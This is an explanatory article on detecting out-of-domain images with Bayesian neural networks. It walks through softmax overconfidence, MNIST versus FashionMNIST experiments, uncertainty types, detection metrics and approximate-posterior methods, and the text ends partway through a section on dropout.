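# Detecting out-of-domain images with the posterior predictive distribution of a Bayesian neural network

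## The detection task and what a Bayesian neural network predicts

Out-of-domain detection is the problem of recognising when an input comes from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-domain. Much of the literature uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) instead of "out-of-domain". One family of methods uses a Bayesian neural network (BNN), a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights (its adjustable numbers) instead of one fixed value for each. Drawing many weight settings from that distribution gives many predictions for a single image. If those predictions are uncertain or conflict, the image may be out-of-domain.

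The need for a detector comes from the way a classifier produces its output. For each image, a network that sorts handwritten digits computes ten raw values, one per digit. These values are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z₀, …, z₉ into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

The ten probabilities always add up to one, and there is no eleventh output for "not a digit", so a picture of a shoe gets its whole probability spread over the ten digits. An even spread, 0.1 for each digit, would be a usable warning. Often the spread is far from even, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute partly to the exponential in the softmax formula. If one logit is 5 and the other nine are 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.94, and raising that logit to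 8 increases the probability to 0.997.

Hendrycks and Gimpel fed a small digit classifier images that were not digits. Its top probability averaged 91% on random Gaussian noise and 92% on typeset letters, higher than its 86% average on the real digits it misclassified. The problem is milder with clothing. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found an average top probability of 0.654 on clothing and 0.991 on digits, but 0.654 is still far above the 0.1 that equal probabilities over ten digits would give. Individual images can also score much higher than the average. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), a digit network gave 343 handwritten characters from other alphabets a confidence of 1, up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. No confidence threshold can reject those characters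 without also rejecting every digit, because no digit can score higher.

### Two datasets in one format

The standard demonstration uses two public image collections. MNIST holds handwritten digits from 0 to 9. FashionMNIST, which Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) introduced in *Fashion-MNIST*, holds product photographs from the online shop Zalando in ten classes: T-shirts and tops, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. Each collection contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and every image is a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image.

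Xiao and colleagues deliberately matched MNIST because they wanted a harder replacement that would run in existing software. They trimmed each photograph, shrank its longest edge to 28 pixels, centred it, inverted its brightness and saved the result in MNIST's file format. A researcher who already has an MNIST program only needs to change the download address. One network can take images from either collection without resizing or any change to its layers, so researchers can test out-of-domain detection by training on digits and testing on clothing, then doing the reverse. Both collections have ten classes, which also keeps uncertainty scores on the same scale.

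Detecting digits with a clothing classifier is harder than the reverse. In Xiao and colleagues' benchmark, a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, reached 97.3% accuracy on MNIST and 89.7% on FashionMNIST. A clothing classifier should be less certain about its own test images, because shirts and pullovers look alike at this size, so digits should stand out less.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the images look different but the labels still apply, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. For a network trained on handwritten digits, typed digits would be a covariate shift, and one might prefer the network to classify them correctly rather than flag them. Images of clothing are a semantic shift, and because every label the network can give them is wrong, flagging them is the only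 good outcome.

### From a posterior to a prediction

Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights, written w. Bayesian training starts instead from a prior, p(w), a distribution that describes which weight settings are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | w), measures how well a given setting accounts for the training data D. For a classifier it is the product, over all training images, of the probability that the network with weights w gives to the correct label. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data have had their effect:

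p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The likelihood is a product over all the training images, so small differences in the probability given to each label compound. A setting that gives each of 60,000 correct labels a probability of 0.99 has a likelihood about 10²⁶⁴ times that of a setting that gives each one 0.98. The posterior therefore concentrates on settings that fit the training labels well. The denominator p(D) is an integral that averages the likelihood over every weight setting the prior allows. In *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) identify this integral as a main reason nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. In practice, researchers use an approximate posterior, and a later section compares the ways of fitting one.

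What the user wants is a prediction for a new image x. The posterior predictive distribution gives the probability of each class y, averaged over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The posterior predictive distribution averages the class probabilities that each weight setting produces for the image, weighted by how probable that setting is after training. As Wilson (2020) points out in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, ordinary training is a special case that amounts to placing the entire posterior on one setting, so the average has only one term.

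The integral runs over every weight in the network, so software estimates it by sampling. It draws R weight settings w₁, …, w_R from the approximate posterior, passes the image through the network once with each, and averages the results:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/R) [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_R)]

Each term on the right is a class distribution, the ten probabilities given by one sampled version of the network. The average is over these probabilities, not the weights. Averaging the logits first would change the resulting confidence, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. The experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks under Model and Parameter Uncertainty* (2023) show 100 samples per image, while Raina and Schmah (2025) drew 500 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets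 using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. With R independent draws, the standard error of any averaged probability is at most 0.5/√R, which is 0.05 for 100 samples and about 0.02 for 500. This bound covers only sampling error, so drawing more samples does not correct for a poor approximate posterior.

### Why the samples might disagree on a shoe

A BNN may be able to detect out-of-domain images because the training data constrain its predictions less on those images. Every weight setting with substantial posterior probability must label most training digits correctly, so the sampled networks should give much the same answer on a new, ordinary 7. The training data don't determine their answers on a shoe, so the networks may disagree about it. Wilson argues more generally that further from the data, more functions remain consistent with the observations, so uncertainty about which one is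 right should grow.

For example, MNIST digits sit inside a black margin. A weight connected to a pixel that is zero in every training image is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the priors on the weights are independent, the posterior of that weight is the same as its prior. A FashionMNIST garment is resized so that its longest edge is 28 pixels, which makes it extend into the margin. Its bright pixels there are multiplied by weights that training never constrained, and these weights vary randomly from one sampled network to the next.

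Networks sampled from the posterior can have different weights but still make the same predictions. Suppose they all rely on a long vertical stroke to recognise a 1. They might then all classify a pair of trousers as a 1 with high confidence. Li and colleagues make this objection to classifiers in general, arguing that a network trained to separate cats from dogs learns whatever features distinguish them, and that an aeroplane may happen to have those features. The posterior describes uncertainty about how to assign labels, not about whether an image belongs to the training distribution. The argument for BNN detection depends on the assumption that uncertainty about the label will usually indicate whether the image belongs to that distribution.

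Researchers disagree about whether that assumption is safe. Jospin and colleagues list high uncertainty on points outside the training distribution as a benefit of BNNs. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, call the expected disagreement "widely assumed" and question it. They studied infinitely wide networks, which allow exact Bayesian inference, and finite networks with a more accurate sampling method than most. They found that proper inference with common architectures did not necessarily give good detection. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) attributes this to the functions that the architecture and the weight prior together make more likely before training, since these shape the uncertainty away from the data. Disagreement on unfamiliar images is best treated as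 a hypothesis to test for each network and each kind of image.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. For example, people would disagree about the label of a digit written halfway between a 4 and a 9, and collecting more digits would not make this one any clearer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. For example, a digit network may be shown a clear picture of a sneaker, but its training data do not determine how it should respond.

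The averaged prediction alone does not distinguish these two cases. Suppose every sampled network gives the careless digit a probability of 0.5 for 4 and 0.5 for 9. For the sneaker, suppose half of the sampled networks predict 4 and the other half predict 9, all with near certainty. The posterior predictive distribution is the same for both images, 0.5 for 4 and 0.5 for 9. The difference appears only in the separate sampled class distributions, which are identical for the digit but conflict for the sneaker. Detectors therefore often use mutual information, which measures that conflict, alongside the entropy of the average.

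In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained five ordinary networks on the same data from a toy problem. All five were consistently uncertain where the training data were ambiguous. In a gap that contained no training data, confidence varied from network to network. A single network's confidence in such a gap therefore gives little information, but the spread between networks gives some.

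The same authors built Dirty-MNIST, which adds deliberately ambiguous digits to MNIST, because clean benchmarks hide confusion between the two kinds of uncertainty. When hardly any in-domain image is ambiguous, as in plain MNIST against FashionMNIST, a detector that flags every unclear image will look as good as one that flags only out-of-domain images. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (Borras, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Dirty-MNIST as the main community standard for testing both kinds of uncertainty in BNNs. The network trains on the plain and ambiguous digits together. An aleatoric score should then separate the ambiguous digits from the plain ones, and an epistemic score should separate FashionMNIST from both.

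Gillis and Trappenberg call the division between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features available to it. The digit between 4 and 9 is irreducibly ambiguous as a 28 by 28 image, but a recording of the pen's movement might show which digit was written. Mukhoti and colleagues add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for in-domain images. It refers to how often each label would occur for such an input, and digit labels have no true frequency for an image of a sneaker.

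### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each image an out-of-domain score and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold. Papers often report two measures of how well a detector works. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-domain image gets a higher score than a random in-domain one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it equals 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of in-domain images that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is just low enough to flag 95% of the out-of-domain ones, so a lower value is better.

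Five invented images are enough to work through both:

| Image | Domain of a digit network | Out-of-domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | In | 0.1 |
| Clear 7 | In | 0.3 |
| Messy 4 | In | 0.8 |
| Coat | Out | 0.6 |
| Sneaker | Out | 0.9 |

Two garments and three digits make six pairs. The sneaker scores higher than all three digits and the coat scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. FPR95 requires detecting at least 95% of the garments, which here means both, so the threshold is 0.6. At that threshold the messy 4 is a false alarm, so FPR95 is 1/3, or about 0.33.

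These definitions treat out-of-domain images as the positive class. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, instead treat in-domain images as positive. Their threshold must accept 95% of in-domain images, and the false positive rate is the share of out-of-domain images that are also accepted. In the example, accepting all three digits means accepting every score up to 0.8. That includes the coat, so the false positive rate is one garment in two, or 0.5. Li and colleagues also use this convention. Two papers can therefore report different values of "FPR95" for identical scores, and a reader has to check the convention before comparing them. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same when the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

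Raina and Schmah's results suggest that Bayesian averaging can improve detection. They trained a BNN and an ordinary network of the same design on 5,000 MNIST digits and used FashionMNIST as the out-of-domain set, counting out-of-domain images as positive. The entropy of the ordinary network's output gave an AUROC of 0.79 and an FPR95 of 71%, while the entropy of the BNN's averaged prediction gave 0.94 and 21%. With only 500 training digits, the AUROC was 0.52 for the ordinary network and 0.83 for the BNN. Part of that gap may be due to the BNN being a better classifier, since it labelled 93% of digits correctly and the ordinary network labelled 84%.

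Ordinary networks sometimes perform better than this. Hein and colleagues trained one on MNIST with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and its top probability alone separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.97. The two studies used different networks, scores and training procedures, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. But a high AUROC for a BNN on this pair of datasets is weak evidence that the Bayesian part helps, unless the same experiment includes a well-trained ordinary network.

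## The MNIST and FashionMNIST experiment step by step

Hubin and Storvik (2019), in *Combining model and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran a version of the standard demonstration that shows the sampled predictions for individual images. They trained a BNN on MNIST digits, drew 100 predictions for each of a few digits and garments, and plotted them beside the images. They then did the same with a BNN trained on FashionMNIST. Their main aim was to build BNNs that work with most of their weights switched off, and they put the out-of-domain plots in a supplement. In 2023 they revised the preprint as *Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks under Model and Parameter Uncertainty* and moved the plots to the main text.

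Hubin and Storvik credit the test to a 2018 tutorial by Nitarshan Rajkumar, who also published code in *bayes-by-backprop* under the name nitarshan. That code implements the method from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, a 2015 paper by Blundell and colleagues, in which every weight has a distribution but none has a switch. Hubin and Storvik applied the same test to a different kind of network.

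### Training the two networks

In most BNNs, only the values of the weights are uncertain. Hubin and Storvik used a latent binary BNN, in which each weight also has a random on/off switch, so the structure of the network is uncertain too. For each weight, training estimates the probability that the switch is on, as well as the mean and variance of the normal distribution from which the weight's value is drawn when it is on.

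The 2019 preprint describes a network with three hidden layers of 400, 600 and 600 units between the 784 pixels and the ten outputs, which gives 919,600 weights, excluding biases. The 2023 preprint describes only two hidden layers, of 400 and 600 units, which reduces the count to 559,600.

The networks may have been the same size. Both preprints compare the latent binary BNN with other methods, and almost all the accuracies for those other methods are identical to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if the architectures differed. The 2019 preprint also reports switch probabilities for three layers of weights, but a network with three hidden layers has four.

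In 2019 every switch's prior probability of being on was fixed at e⁻², about 0.14, but in 2023 Hubin and Storvik estimated the settings of the prior from the training data. In both versions they trained each network for 250 passes through the training images and repeated the experiment ten times.

Swapping the datasets means training a second network from scratch on images of garments, with the same settings. Its ten outputs stand for types of clothing, so its prediction for a handwritten 3 is a set of probabilities for trousers, sneakers and so on.

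Both networks classified their own test images reasonably well. When Hubin and Storvik averaged ten samples per image, the median accuracy over the ten runs was 96.7% for digits and 86.7% for clothing in 2019, and 98.1% and 88.3% in 2023. Accuracy matters for the out-of-domain test because a network that had learned very little could be uncertain about every image, including those from its own domain.

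### Drawing 100 predictions for one image

The program draws a new network for each prediction. It turns each weight's switch on or off at random, using the probability learned in training. It sets the weight to zero if the switch is off and otherwise draws a value from that weight's normal distribution. It then runs the image through the network and repeats this until it has 100 predictions.

In a single draw from the digit network, only about 6% of the weights were on in 2019 and 9% in 2023. The sampled networks therefore differ both in which connections they have and in how strong those connections are.

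The images come from the two test sets, so neither network was trained on them. The in-domain test images act as a control. If the digit network's uncertainty were as high for new digits as for garments, it would be useless for telling the two apart.

### Reading the charts

Each image has a bar chart of the ten classes beside it. The height of a bar is the class's vote share, the fraction of the 100 sampled networks that give that class the highest probability. If 73 networks give their highest probability to 3, the bar for 3 has a height of 73%. The bar is green for the correct class and blue for the others. An out-of-domain image has no correct class, so only the heights matter.

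A yellow line shows the probability of each class averaged over the same 100 samples. These averages estimate the posterior predictive distribution. A dashed line marks 95%, the threshold for Hubin and Storvik's doubt option. Under this rule, the classifier declines to answer unless a yellow line is above the dashed line, regardless of the bars.

The bars and the yellow lines can differ widely because a vote records which class had the highest probability but not the margin. Suppose each of the 100 samples gives class 3 a probability of 0.6 and class 8 a probability of 0.4. All of them vote for 3, so its bar reaches 100%, but its yellow line is at 60%. The bars alone would make the prediction look certain, while the classifier would abstain under the doubt option.

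Some invented cases show what the chart can and can't distinguish. In each one, classes 3 and 8 share all or nearly all of the probability:

| What the 100 samples predict | Vote share of 3 | Averaged probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All give 3 a probability of 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 |
| All give 3 a probability of 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 60 give 3 a probability of 1; 40 give 8 a probability of 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
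| 60 give 3 a probability of 0.7; 40 give it 0.45 | 60% | 0.60 |

Unlike the averaged probability alone, the bars can distinguish samples that all have the same uncertain prediction from samples that predict different classes. But small differences between samples can also split the vote. If 60 samples give class 3 a probability of 0.7 and the other 40 give it 0.45, the chart is identical to the one for 60 samples that give class 3 a probability of 1 and 40 that give class 8 a probability of 1. Telling these cases apart requires the 100 separate class distributions, which the chart doesn't show.

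A high averaged probability (the yellow line) guarantees a high vote share (the bar). A sample that votes for another class can give class 3 a probability of at most 0.5, so if the vote share of class 3 is V, its averaged probability is at most V + 0.5(1 − V). For this to reach 0.95, V must be at least 0.9, which means at least 90 of the 100 samples must vote for the class. A high vote share guarantees much less about the averaged probability. With ten classes, a class can come first with a probability barely above 0.1, so even a unanimous vote only guarantees an averaged probability above 0.1.

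### Results for individual images

Hubin and Storvik report that the network trained on MNIST made highly confident predictions for digits, with almost no variation among the 100 samples. For garments, the samples usually gave low-confidence predictions, "with some exceptions". They reached the same conclusions when they trained the network on FashionMNIST and tested it on MNIST digits. In 2023 they added that two variants of the network, in which the switches within a layer can depend on each other, gave nearly identical results, but they omitted those plots to save space.

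This is the pattern we would expect from the argument for BNN detection, and it appeared in both directions. The plots can't show how reliable it is, because they cover only a few images from one of the ten training runs. Neither preprint reports how many exceptions there were, which matters because a detector would miss those images. Even if someone picked ten garments at random and found no confident predictions among them, the true rate of confident predictions could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

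The description of the in-domain images also can't hold for the whole clothing test set. In both preprints, more than half of the test garments didn't pass the 95% threshold in the accuracy tests, which averaged ten samples per image. A typical garment would therefore have its highest yellow line below the dashed line, even though it is in-domain. Any garments with near-unanimous, highly confident predictions are among the easier ones.

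Hubin and Storvik also plotted test images that the networks misclassified. Most of these had low averaged probabilities too, and the correct class usually still received some votes. They checked whether fewer than 95 of the 100 samples voted for a wrong class and at least 6 voted for the right one. They note that a person would also hesitate over many of these images.

An unusual 4 and a photograph of a coat can therefore produce similar charts. This may not matter if the goal is only to avoid wrong answers, because declining to answer is reasonable in both cases. It is more of a problem when trying to detect images from a new source, since a batch of messy digits could raise the same alarm as a batch of clothing.

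### Entropy curves for out-of-domain images

A second test in both preprints summarises the predictions for many out-of-domain images in a single curve. Following *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Louizos and Welling, 2017), Hubin and Storvik want predictions on these images to be as inconclusive as possible, ideally with equal probability for every class.

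To study overconfidence far from the training data, Louizos and Welling rotated a handwritten 3. An ordinary network gave a high probability to a wrong digit once the image was rotated by 90 degrees, while a Bayesian version was much less confident. A rotated 3 is still a 3 (a covariate shift), but a garment belongs to none of the digit classes (a semantic shift), so there is more reason for the network to spread its probability evenly across the digits in Hubin and Storvik's test.

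The test uses predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged class probabilities, to measure how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability. When k classes share the probability equally, it is ln k, or about 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for all ten.

Hubin and Storvik computed this value for each out-of-domain image and plotted a cumulative curve. The height of the curve at a given entropy is the share of images with that entropy or less. A network that spreads its probability almost evenly on every garment produces a curve that stays near zero until just before 2.30 and then rises steeply. The 2023 preprint therefore describes the ideal as a curve close to the lower right corner.

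They drew the curves for five kinds of BNN, which all had the same hidden layers:

- the latent binary BNN;
- a dense BNN, in which every weight is always on, with a Gaussian prior;
- a dense BNN whose prior mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian;
- a network with Concrete dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and learns how often to do so in each layer;
- a BNN with a horseshoe prior, which pulls most weights strongly towards zero.

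The network with Concrete dropout was overconfident on out-of-domain images, where its predictions were far from uniform. The horseshoe network's predictions were closest to uniform, and those of the two dense BNNs fell in between. In 2019 Hubin and Storvik reported that their latent binary BNN was on a par with the dense BNNs when trained on digits, and close to the horseshoe network when trained on clothing. In 2023 they said only that it was on a par with the dense BNNs.

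The 2023 curves also include a pruned version of the latent binary BNN, which keeps only the weights whose switches have more than a 50% probability of being on. Pruning left about 8% of the weights in the digit network and 11% in the clothing network. By this measure, the pruned networks handled out-of-domain images about as well as the unpruned ones, which supports Hubin and Storvik's main argument that most of the weights are unnecessary.

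All these curves come from the tenth training run, which matters most for Concrete dropout. Across the ten runs, its accuracy on digits with ten samples ranged from 89.6% to 98.6%, while the latent binary BNN's ranged only from 96.6% to 97.1% in 2019. Entropy may not vary as much as accuracy, but with accuracy varying this much, a single run is weak evidence that Concrete dropout is overconfident on garments.

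### High entropy is not the same as separation

The horseshoe network's good result is less impressive than it looks because its predictions were also closer to uniform on in-domain images. Hubin and Storvik point this out and call the network "extremely underconfident". On MNIST, its highest averaged probability exceeded 95% for only 3 of the 10,000 test digits, although it labelled 98% of them correctly.

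The problem is clearer with a broken classifier that outputs 0.1 for every class, whatever the image. Its curve is perfect because every garment has the maximum entropy of 2.30. But every digit has the same entropy, so the network is useless as a detector, with an AUROC of 0.5.

Less extreme networks can mislead in the same way. Here are invented entropies for two digit networks:

| Network | Three digits | Three garments | AUROC |
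|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00, 2.15, 2.25 | 2.10, 2.20, 2.30 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.80, 1.00, 1.20 | 1 |

Network A would do better on the entropy test, because its predictions for garments all have an entropy above 2. Network B's predictions are never close to uniform, but any threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 separates its digits from its garments perfectly. A detector needs out-of-domain images to have higher entropy than in-domain ones, but that entropy doesn't have to be close to the maximum.

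A second curve for in-domain images would fix the test. Suppose a detector flags every image with an entropy above some threshold. At that threshold, the height of the in-domain curve is the share of in-domain images that the detector does not flag, and the height of the out-of-domain curve is the share of out-of-domain images that it misses. The vertical distance between the curves is therefore the detection rate minus the false positive rate. This distance is 1 for network B at an entropy of 0.5, but it never exceeds 1/3 for network A.

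The same caution applies to the latent binary BNN's best result, when it was trained on clothing and came close to the horseshoe network on digits. The latent binary BNN was also unsure about many in-domain garments, so some of its high entropy on digits may come from a general lack of confidence. The curve for digits alone can't show how much.

The 2023 preprint gives no AUROC for the out-of-domain test and no in-domain curves alongside the out-of-domain ones. Raina and Schmah's AUROC for digits against clothing can't be used instead, because they used a different BNN and far fewer training digits. Hubin and Storvik have published the code for their experiments, so the missing comparison should be fairly easy to run. It would require the predictive entropy of all 10,000 images in each test set, preferably for all ten training runs.

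The journal version, *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hubin and Storvik, 2024), omits the experiment. It keeps the doubt option with its 95% threshold but drops the charts for individual out-of-domain images and the entropy curves. Its remaining results on uncertainty concern test images from the same dataset as the training images. Anyone who cites this work as evidence for out-of-domain detection therefore has to rely on the two preprints, though the omission doesn't show that their findings were wrong.

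## Choosing and sampling an approximate posterior

Nobody can draw networks from the exact posterior of a realistic BNN, so Hubin and Storvik drew the 100 networks behind each of their charts from an approximation. Common approximations differ in how many numbers they store, how they produce a new network and how much computing time they need. The networks they produce also disagree by different amounts on unfamiliar images, so the choice of approximation affects detection.

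### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Bayes' theorem makes it easy to compare two weight settings. One pass through the training data gives p(D | w) p(w) for each, and the ratio of the two results equals the ratio of the settings' posterior probabilities. Averaging over all the settings is much harder. Hubin and Storvik's smaller network has 559,600 weights, so trying just two values for each would mean evaluating 2⁵⁵⁹⁶⁰⁰ networks, a number with more than 168,000 digits. The integral that defines the average also has no exact formula, because the functions between the layers are nonlinear.

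The posterior has a huge number of separate peaks, or modes. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. A layer with D units therefore has D! equivalent orderings, as Kurle, Klushyn and Herbrich point out in *BALI* (2024). With hidden layers of 400 and 600 units, each good weight setting has about 10²²⁷⁷ equivalent copies.

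The copies all make the same predictions, so sampling around only one of them loses nothing. But they can cause problems for a method that fits a single bell-shaped distribution to the whole posterior. Kurle and colleagues explain that such a fit tends to favour regions where the modes overlap, for example close to the prior, and the resulting networks can fit the data badly.

### Mean-field variational inference

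Variational inference uses optimisation to find the member of a family of simple distributions q(w) that is closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, each weight has an independent normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, the best-known algorithm for this.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

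KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)]

Here E_q means an average over weights drawn from q. The formula contains the unknown posterior, but substituting Bayes' theorem for it and rearranging gives:

log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The left-hand side of the first equation doesn't depend on q, so any increase in the ELBO reduces the KL divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount. This divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed log p(D). ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, where the evidence is p(D). The ELBO's first term is higher when networks drawn from q give high probability to the correct training labels, and its second term lowers the ELBO when q is far from the prior. Neither term requires computing p(D), which is intractable.

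Training needs to know how a small change in μ or σ would affect the ELBO. Bayes by Backprop gets this by separating the randomness from the quantities it is learning:

w = μ + σε, where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution

If μ = 0.3, σ = 0.1 and the draw is ε = 1.5, the weight is 0.45. With ε held fixed, raising μ by a small amount raises the weight by the same amount, and raising σ by that amount raises the weight by 1.5 times as much. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing how a network's error depends on its weights, can therefore also compute how the error depends on μ and σ.

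To keep σ positive, the program stores an unrestricted number ρ and sets σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)). Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Draw an ε for every weight and compute w = μ + σε.
3. Run the batch through this network. Compute the cost, which is log q(w) − log p(w) minus the log-likelihood of the labels, scaled up from the batch to the full training set.
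4. Use backpropagation to find g, the gradient of the cost with respect to each weight.
5. Compute the gradient for μ, which is g plus the direct effect of μ on log q(w). The gradient for ρ is gε / (1 + exp(−ρ)) plus the direct effect of ρ.
6. Move μ and ρ a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, then repeat with a new batch and new draws.

We can work out where σ should settle. Suppose the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and let h be the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood as that weight varies. Setting the derivative of the ELBO with respect to σ to zero gives:

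σ² = 1 / (1/s² + h)

A weight that strongly affects the fit has a large h and a narrow distribution. A weight attached to MNIST's black margin has an h of 0, so its σ equals s, the width of the prior. Mean-field inference therefore preserves the variation in that weight, which an image of a garment can expose if it has nonzero pixels in the margin.

The method stores two numbers per weight, and Blundell and colleagues found that each training step took about twice as long as with dropout, which is described below. They also tried learning the prior's settings during training, but this made the results worse. A prior has only a few settings, which quickly adapted to the poor initial weights and then made it harder for the weights to change. Hubin and Storvik learned the prior's settings in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks under Model and Parameter Uncertainty* for at most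 the first 20 passes through the data, then fixed them.

### What the independence assumption costs

Weights in a trained network usually depend on each other, because a change in one can compensate for a change in another. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have nearly the same brightness in every training digit. The data then determine the sum of their weights to a hidden unit quite precisely, but barely constrain how that sum is divided between them. If the two weights have a normal posterior with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, the independent distribution with the smallest KL divergence gives each weight a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44.

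The table shows how much the contribution of these pixels to the hidden unit varies between sampled networks:

| Image | Contribution | Standard deviation, exact posterior | Standard deviation, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit with both pixels lit | w₁ + w₂ | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Garment with only one lit | w₁ | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The garment produces more than twice as much variation as the digit under the exact posterior, but less than the digit under the mean-field approximation. A real network combines many such contributions, so the overall ranking of the images may stay the same, but the approximation still weakens the difference in variation that a detector relies on.

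*Implicit Variational Inference for High-Dimensional Posteriors* (Uppal, Boomsma and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar problem in a small regression task with a gap in the training data. Their network had only 105 parameters, so they could compare mean-field inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. The mean-field network was far too confident in the gap.

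### Adding switches and flows

The latent binary BNN in Hubin and Storvik's experiment keeps the independence assumption but stores a third number for each weight, the probability α that the weight is on. The prior has the same form, with a spike of probability at exactly zero and a normal distribution for weights that are on.

The switches complicate training, because a weight that jumps between off and on provides no gradient for α. During training, Hubin and Storvik therefore replace each switch with a smooth version:

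γ = sigmoid((logit(α) − logit(ν)) / δ), where ν is uniform between 0 and 1

The logit function is log(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid, and is unrelated to a classifier's logits. When δ is small, γ is close to 1 if ν is below α and close to 0 otherwise, so the switch is nearly on with probability α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a draw of ν = 0.05 gives γ = 0.999, while ν = 0.3 gives about 0.000001. After training, the program goes back to switches that are exactly 0 or 1.

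An uncertain switch can add a lot of variation to a weight. If a weight is on with probability α, and has mean μ and standard deviation σ when it is on, its overall variance is α(σ² + (1 − α)μ²). With μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, a weight that is always on has a standard deviation of 0.1, but one that is on half the time has a standard deviation of 0.21. This extra variation can increase disagreement on digits as well as garments, so it doesn't necessarily improve detection.

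Giving every weight its average value, αμ, avoids sampling and saves time. But it produces only one prediction per image, so there is no disagreement to measure.

Hubin and Storvik call the independence assumption "rather crude". Skaaret-Lund, Storvik and Hubin (2023), in *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows*, relax it by giving each unit i a random multiplier zᵢ. The multiplier scales the means of all the weights leaving that unit, so they vary together. To give the multipliers a flexible distribution, the method starts with simple random numbers z₀ and passes them through K invertible transformations, known as a normalizing flow. The log density of the result is:

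log q(z_K) = log q(z₀) − Σ log |det(∂z_k / ∂z_{k−1})|

The determinant measures how much each transformation stretches or squeezes the space around a point. Stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume, so the density falls.

Skaaret-Lund and colleagues also speed up training by sampling the total input to each unit instead of the weights. On a network with hidden layers of 400 and 600 units, one pass through the training data took 13 seconds for the original latent binary BNN, 4 seconds with this shortcut and 17 seconds with both the shortcut and the flow. Their 250 passes would therefore take about 54, 17 and 71 minutes, respectively.

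The flow raised median accuracy from 98.1% to 98.4% on MNIST and from 88.7% to 89.8% on FashionMNIST. It has not been shown to improve out-of-domain detection on this pair of datasets, because the out-of-domain test used simulated points in a plane. In that test, predictive entropy was extremely low in some regions away from the training clusters, so the more flexible posterior did not guarantee uncertainty there.

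### Dropout, Laplace, ensembles and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

**Dropout** randomly switches off units during training. It is normally turned off for prediction, but leaving it on gives a different network on every pass. This is the easiest way to get samples, because it needs only one trained network and a dropout rate. However, a fixed rate doesn't adjust to the amount of data. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues trained networks on five clusters of points and found that dropout gave highly confident predictions almost everywhere except at the boundaries between classes, even with only ten points per cluster. Their BNNs gave uncertain predictions across most of the space, and the predictions became more confident with more data.

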